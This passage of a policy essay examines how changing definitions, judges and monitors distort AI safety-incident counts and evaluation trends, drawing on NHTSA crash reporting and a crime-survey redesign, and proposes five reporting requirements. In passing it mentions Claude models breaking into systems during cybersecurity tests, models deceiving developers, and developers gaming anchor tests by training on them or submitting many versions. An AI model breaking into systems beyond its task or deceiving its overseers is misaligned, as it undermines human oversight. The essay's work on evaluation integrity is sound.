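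The state laws will probably produce few reports, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests would probably not have counted in any of the three states, but they might have counted under the EU Code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

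With so few incidents, chance alone can make one year look worse than another. If seven incidents occur over two equally risky years, they will split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time.

California's law contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition for incident reports covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) only if it leads to death or injury. The definition in the whistleblower protections also covers theft that leads to property damage. If the California Legislature applied the wider definition to incident reports, the number of reported incidents could rise without any change in harm.

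Outsiders won't be able to count the incidents again under a fixed definition, because all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The states will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Crash reports before and after June 2025

Official US data on self-driving car crashes is an example of a series whose reporting rules have already changed. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. On June 16, 2025, it changed what companies must report. They can now leave out a minor crash if another vehicle hit the self-driving car and they expect no more than $1,000 in damage. When a crash involves several companies, usually only one of them has to report it.

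Both changes lower the number of reports even if the cars crash just as often. NHTSA had good reasons for them. It explains in a notice about the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to help its investigators. NHTSA keeps the older data in a separate archive, which makes the break in the series easy to see. But companies switched to the new rules on a single day, so there was no overlap from which to measure the effect on the number of reports.

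The crash count also depends on how well each company detects crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to contact it. Companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, and the reports can serve that purpose even if they don't show a reliable trend.

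AI regulators could avoid some of these problems by collecting denominators from the start. The most useful would be the number of sessions, the hours AI agents worked, and the number of tasks in which a model could affect real systems. Regulators also need to know how much of this activity anyone monitored. Anthropic's count of four known break-ins is more informative because the company also disclosed how many transcripts it had searched. Regulators should assign each incident to the year it happened, since Anthropic found one of those break-ins seven months after it happened. The state reporting forms already ask for the date of the incident.

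Because NHTSA narrowed its rules, analysts can make the series more consistent by removing old reports that the new rules would not cover, where the records are detailed enough. A widened definition is harder to correct for, because the incidents it adds were not recorded in earlier years. The regulator then has to keep counting under the old definition for a while.

### A crime survey that used both versions

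The US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran such an overlap when it redesigned its national survey of crime victims. The survey asks a large sample of households about crimes they have experienced, including those they didn't report to the police. The new questionnaire gave people more prompts to help them remember incidents and asked more directly about rape and sexual assault. From January 1992 to June 1993, interviewers used the old questionnaire with half of the sample and the new one with the other half.

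The new questionnaire recorded about 50% more violent crime, about 20% more burglaries and roughly two and a half times as many rapes, while robbery and car theft showed no clear change. Without the overlap, the higher counts from the better questionnaire would have looked like a sharp rise in crime. Statisticians used the two sets of results to adjust the older rates and continue the long-term series. A single conversion factor would have failed because the effect differed so much between types of crime.

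Splitting the sample limited the number of extra interviews but made each half's results less precise. AI developers can avoid this loss of precision by having both judges score the same transcripts. A survey can't easily give the same people both questionnaires, because answering the first changes how they answer the second.

### Five proposed requirements

The requirements below are proposals, and none of the four sets of rules contains them in this form. They would apply to any figure a developer uses to claim that a new model is safer, or no riskier, than an earlier one.

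1. When a developer changes a test, judge or monitor, it runs the old and new versions on the same models, including at least two earlier ones, and publishes both sets of results.
2. When a developer or regulator changes a definition or threshold, it reports results under both wordings for at least a year.
3. The developer keeps its test transcripts, scores, judge instructions and a working copy of each model for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.
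4. The developer publishes a dated log of changes to its tools, tests and definitions, with the measured effect of each change.
5. An outside body holds a set of undisclosed anchor tests and runs them on each new model and its predecessor.

For incident reports, the second proposal would need little more than an extra box on the form. The company would tick it if the incident would also have counted under the old definition.

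The third proposal uses the retention period that the Illinois General Assembly set for audit reports. Existing rules on keeping evidence are weaker. The EU Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for ten years, but not every transcript. The states require developers to keep information redacted from published documents for five years, but this doesn't cover transcripts that were never part of those documents.

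New York may be able to adopt some of the proposals without a new law. The state legislature authorised the office that will run the scheme to consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. That power could plausibly cover the log of changes and the results under two definitions. It is less clear that the office could make a developer run additional tests or give an outside body access to an old model.

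### Cost, confidentiality and training to the test

Cost is a serious objection for small developers. The state laws already reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. The proposals could likewise require small developers to keep only their transcripts and a log. The cost is easier to justify for large developers, especially those that already re-test older models at each release.

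Regulators take the burden of reporting seriously. NHTSA estimates that its crash reporting order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, the equivalent of about ten full-time jobs. Removing some kinds of report saved 5,639 hours a year, and NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses partly because of the extra work.

A greater danger is that developers would delay improving their tools to avoid an overlap run. A rule could let them switch immediately and finish the overlap within, say, 90 days, as long as they didn't claim an improvement by comparing results from the two tools in the meantime. A developer that discovered a serious blind spot could then fix it the same day.

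Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some material confidential. Transcripts of weapons tests could help an attacker, and conversations with real users contain private information. The proposals don't require anyone to publish either, and the duty to keep transcripts could be limited to test sessions. A public log could list each change to a judge, with the new version number, the date and the effect on scores, while only an auditor saw the judge's instructions. Illinois's auditors already have access to unredacted documents. They would also need the right to say publicly whether a claimed trend was sound, since METR has found that the most informative evidence can be the part a developer redacts.

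The hardest objection to answer is that developers will train their models to do well on any test a regulator requires. Keeping the anchor tests secret helps, and the EU Code offers a model for this by barring signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. But a developer could still train on similar scenarios of its own, so the outside body would need to keep adding new scenarios.

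Secrecy also fails if a developer can take the test repeatedly. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model that all misbehave in 2% of cases, and the outside body runs 1,000 sessions on each. The best version would typically score about 1.2% by chance alone. A developer that released this version could report a 40% improvement without making the model any safer. The outside body should therefore test only the version the developer intends to release, and publish every result.

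Regulators could weaken the incentive further if they required developers to publish their anchor scores but set no pass mark. A developer would still want a good score, but it wouldn't have to delay a release to get one. However, a bad score would have no automatic consequence, so regulators would need other grounds for stopping a dangerous release.
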